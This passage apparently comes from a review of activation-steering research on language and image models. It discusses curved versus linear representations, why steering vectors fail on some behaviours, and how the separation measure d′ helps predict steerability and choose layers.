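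In text-to-image models, *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) measured how much of an attribute's path a straight line misses. The share grew with the range covered, reaching 14% for facial expression and 25% for hair curliness over the full range. The curved method also predicted the movement of activations for new random seeds more accurately than a straight one, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 against 0.37. Testing on new seeds is a useful check because the curve's extra freedom could let it overfit.

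*Curveball Steering* (2026) varied the curvature directly, using artificial data on patches of a sphere. The advantage of its curved method over straight steering grew with the curvature, and straight steering moved points further off the surface as its strength increased. The experiment doesn't show how a language model would respond to being moved off the surface.

### Predicting when steering fails

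Steering along a straight line often fails, and some researchers take this as evidence of curved features. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Braun computed each steering vector from 250 pairs of prompts with opposite answers and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

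Two properties of the training activations predicted how well steering worked. One was directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference for each pair. The other was how well the two kinds of answer separate along the vector:

d′ = (distance between the two averages) / (typical standard deviation within each group)

The difference for a single pair was typically about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If the differences within a behaviour are all about equally long, their average cosine with the steering vector is the inverse of this ratio, which is about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least. Even for the most steerable behaviours, the steering vector's direction accounts for only about a quarter of a typical difference's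 squared length.

Braun concludes that steering fails where a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly, and suggests that such behaviours have nonlinear representations. But Braun didn't try steering along a curve, and low agreement could also arise if different questions involve different linear features. Or the feature may be linear but the estimated direction wrong. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) supports this last explanation with artificial features in superposition, where measures of separation closely tracked whether the estimated direction matched the true one. Similar measures predicted steerability in several families of language models, though the paper didn't test whether better separation causes better steering.

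Braun also found that other linear directions could separate the two kinds of answer, even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. This means little, because a flat boundary can separate almost any 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels.

The measure d′ is useful in practice even if its explanation is uncertain. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used it to choose the layer for steering in three newer models. On multiple-choice questions about five behaviours, trying only the three layers with the highest d′ achieved a median of 97% of the best improvement found across 22 layers. In Gemma-2-9B, steering along a straight line raised the share of answers that preferred an immediate reward from 24% to 98%. However, when the models wrote open-ended text, an activation's position along the steering direction didn't reliably predict whether steering would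 succeed on individual prompts.

Researchers could test whether curvature causes the failures by comparing straight and curved steering on the behaviours that are hardest to steer. They would first need examples with intermediate degrees of each behaviour, because questions with two opposite answers give only two averages, which are too few to fit a curve.
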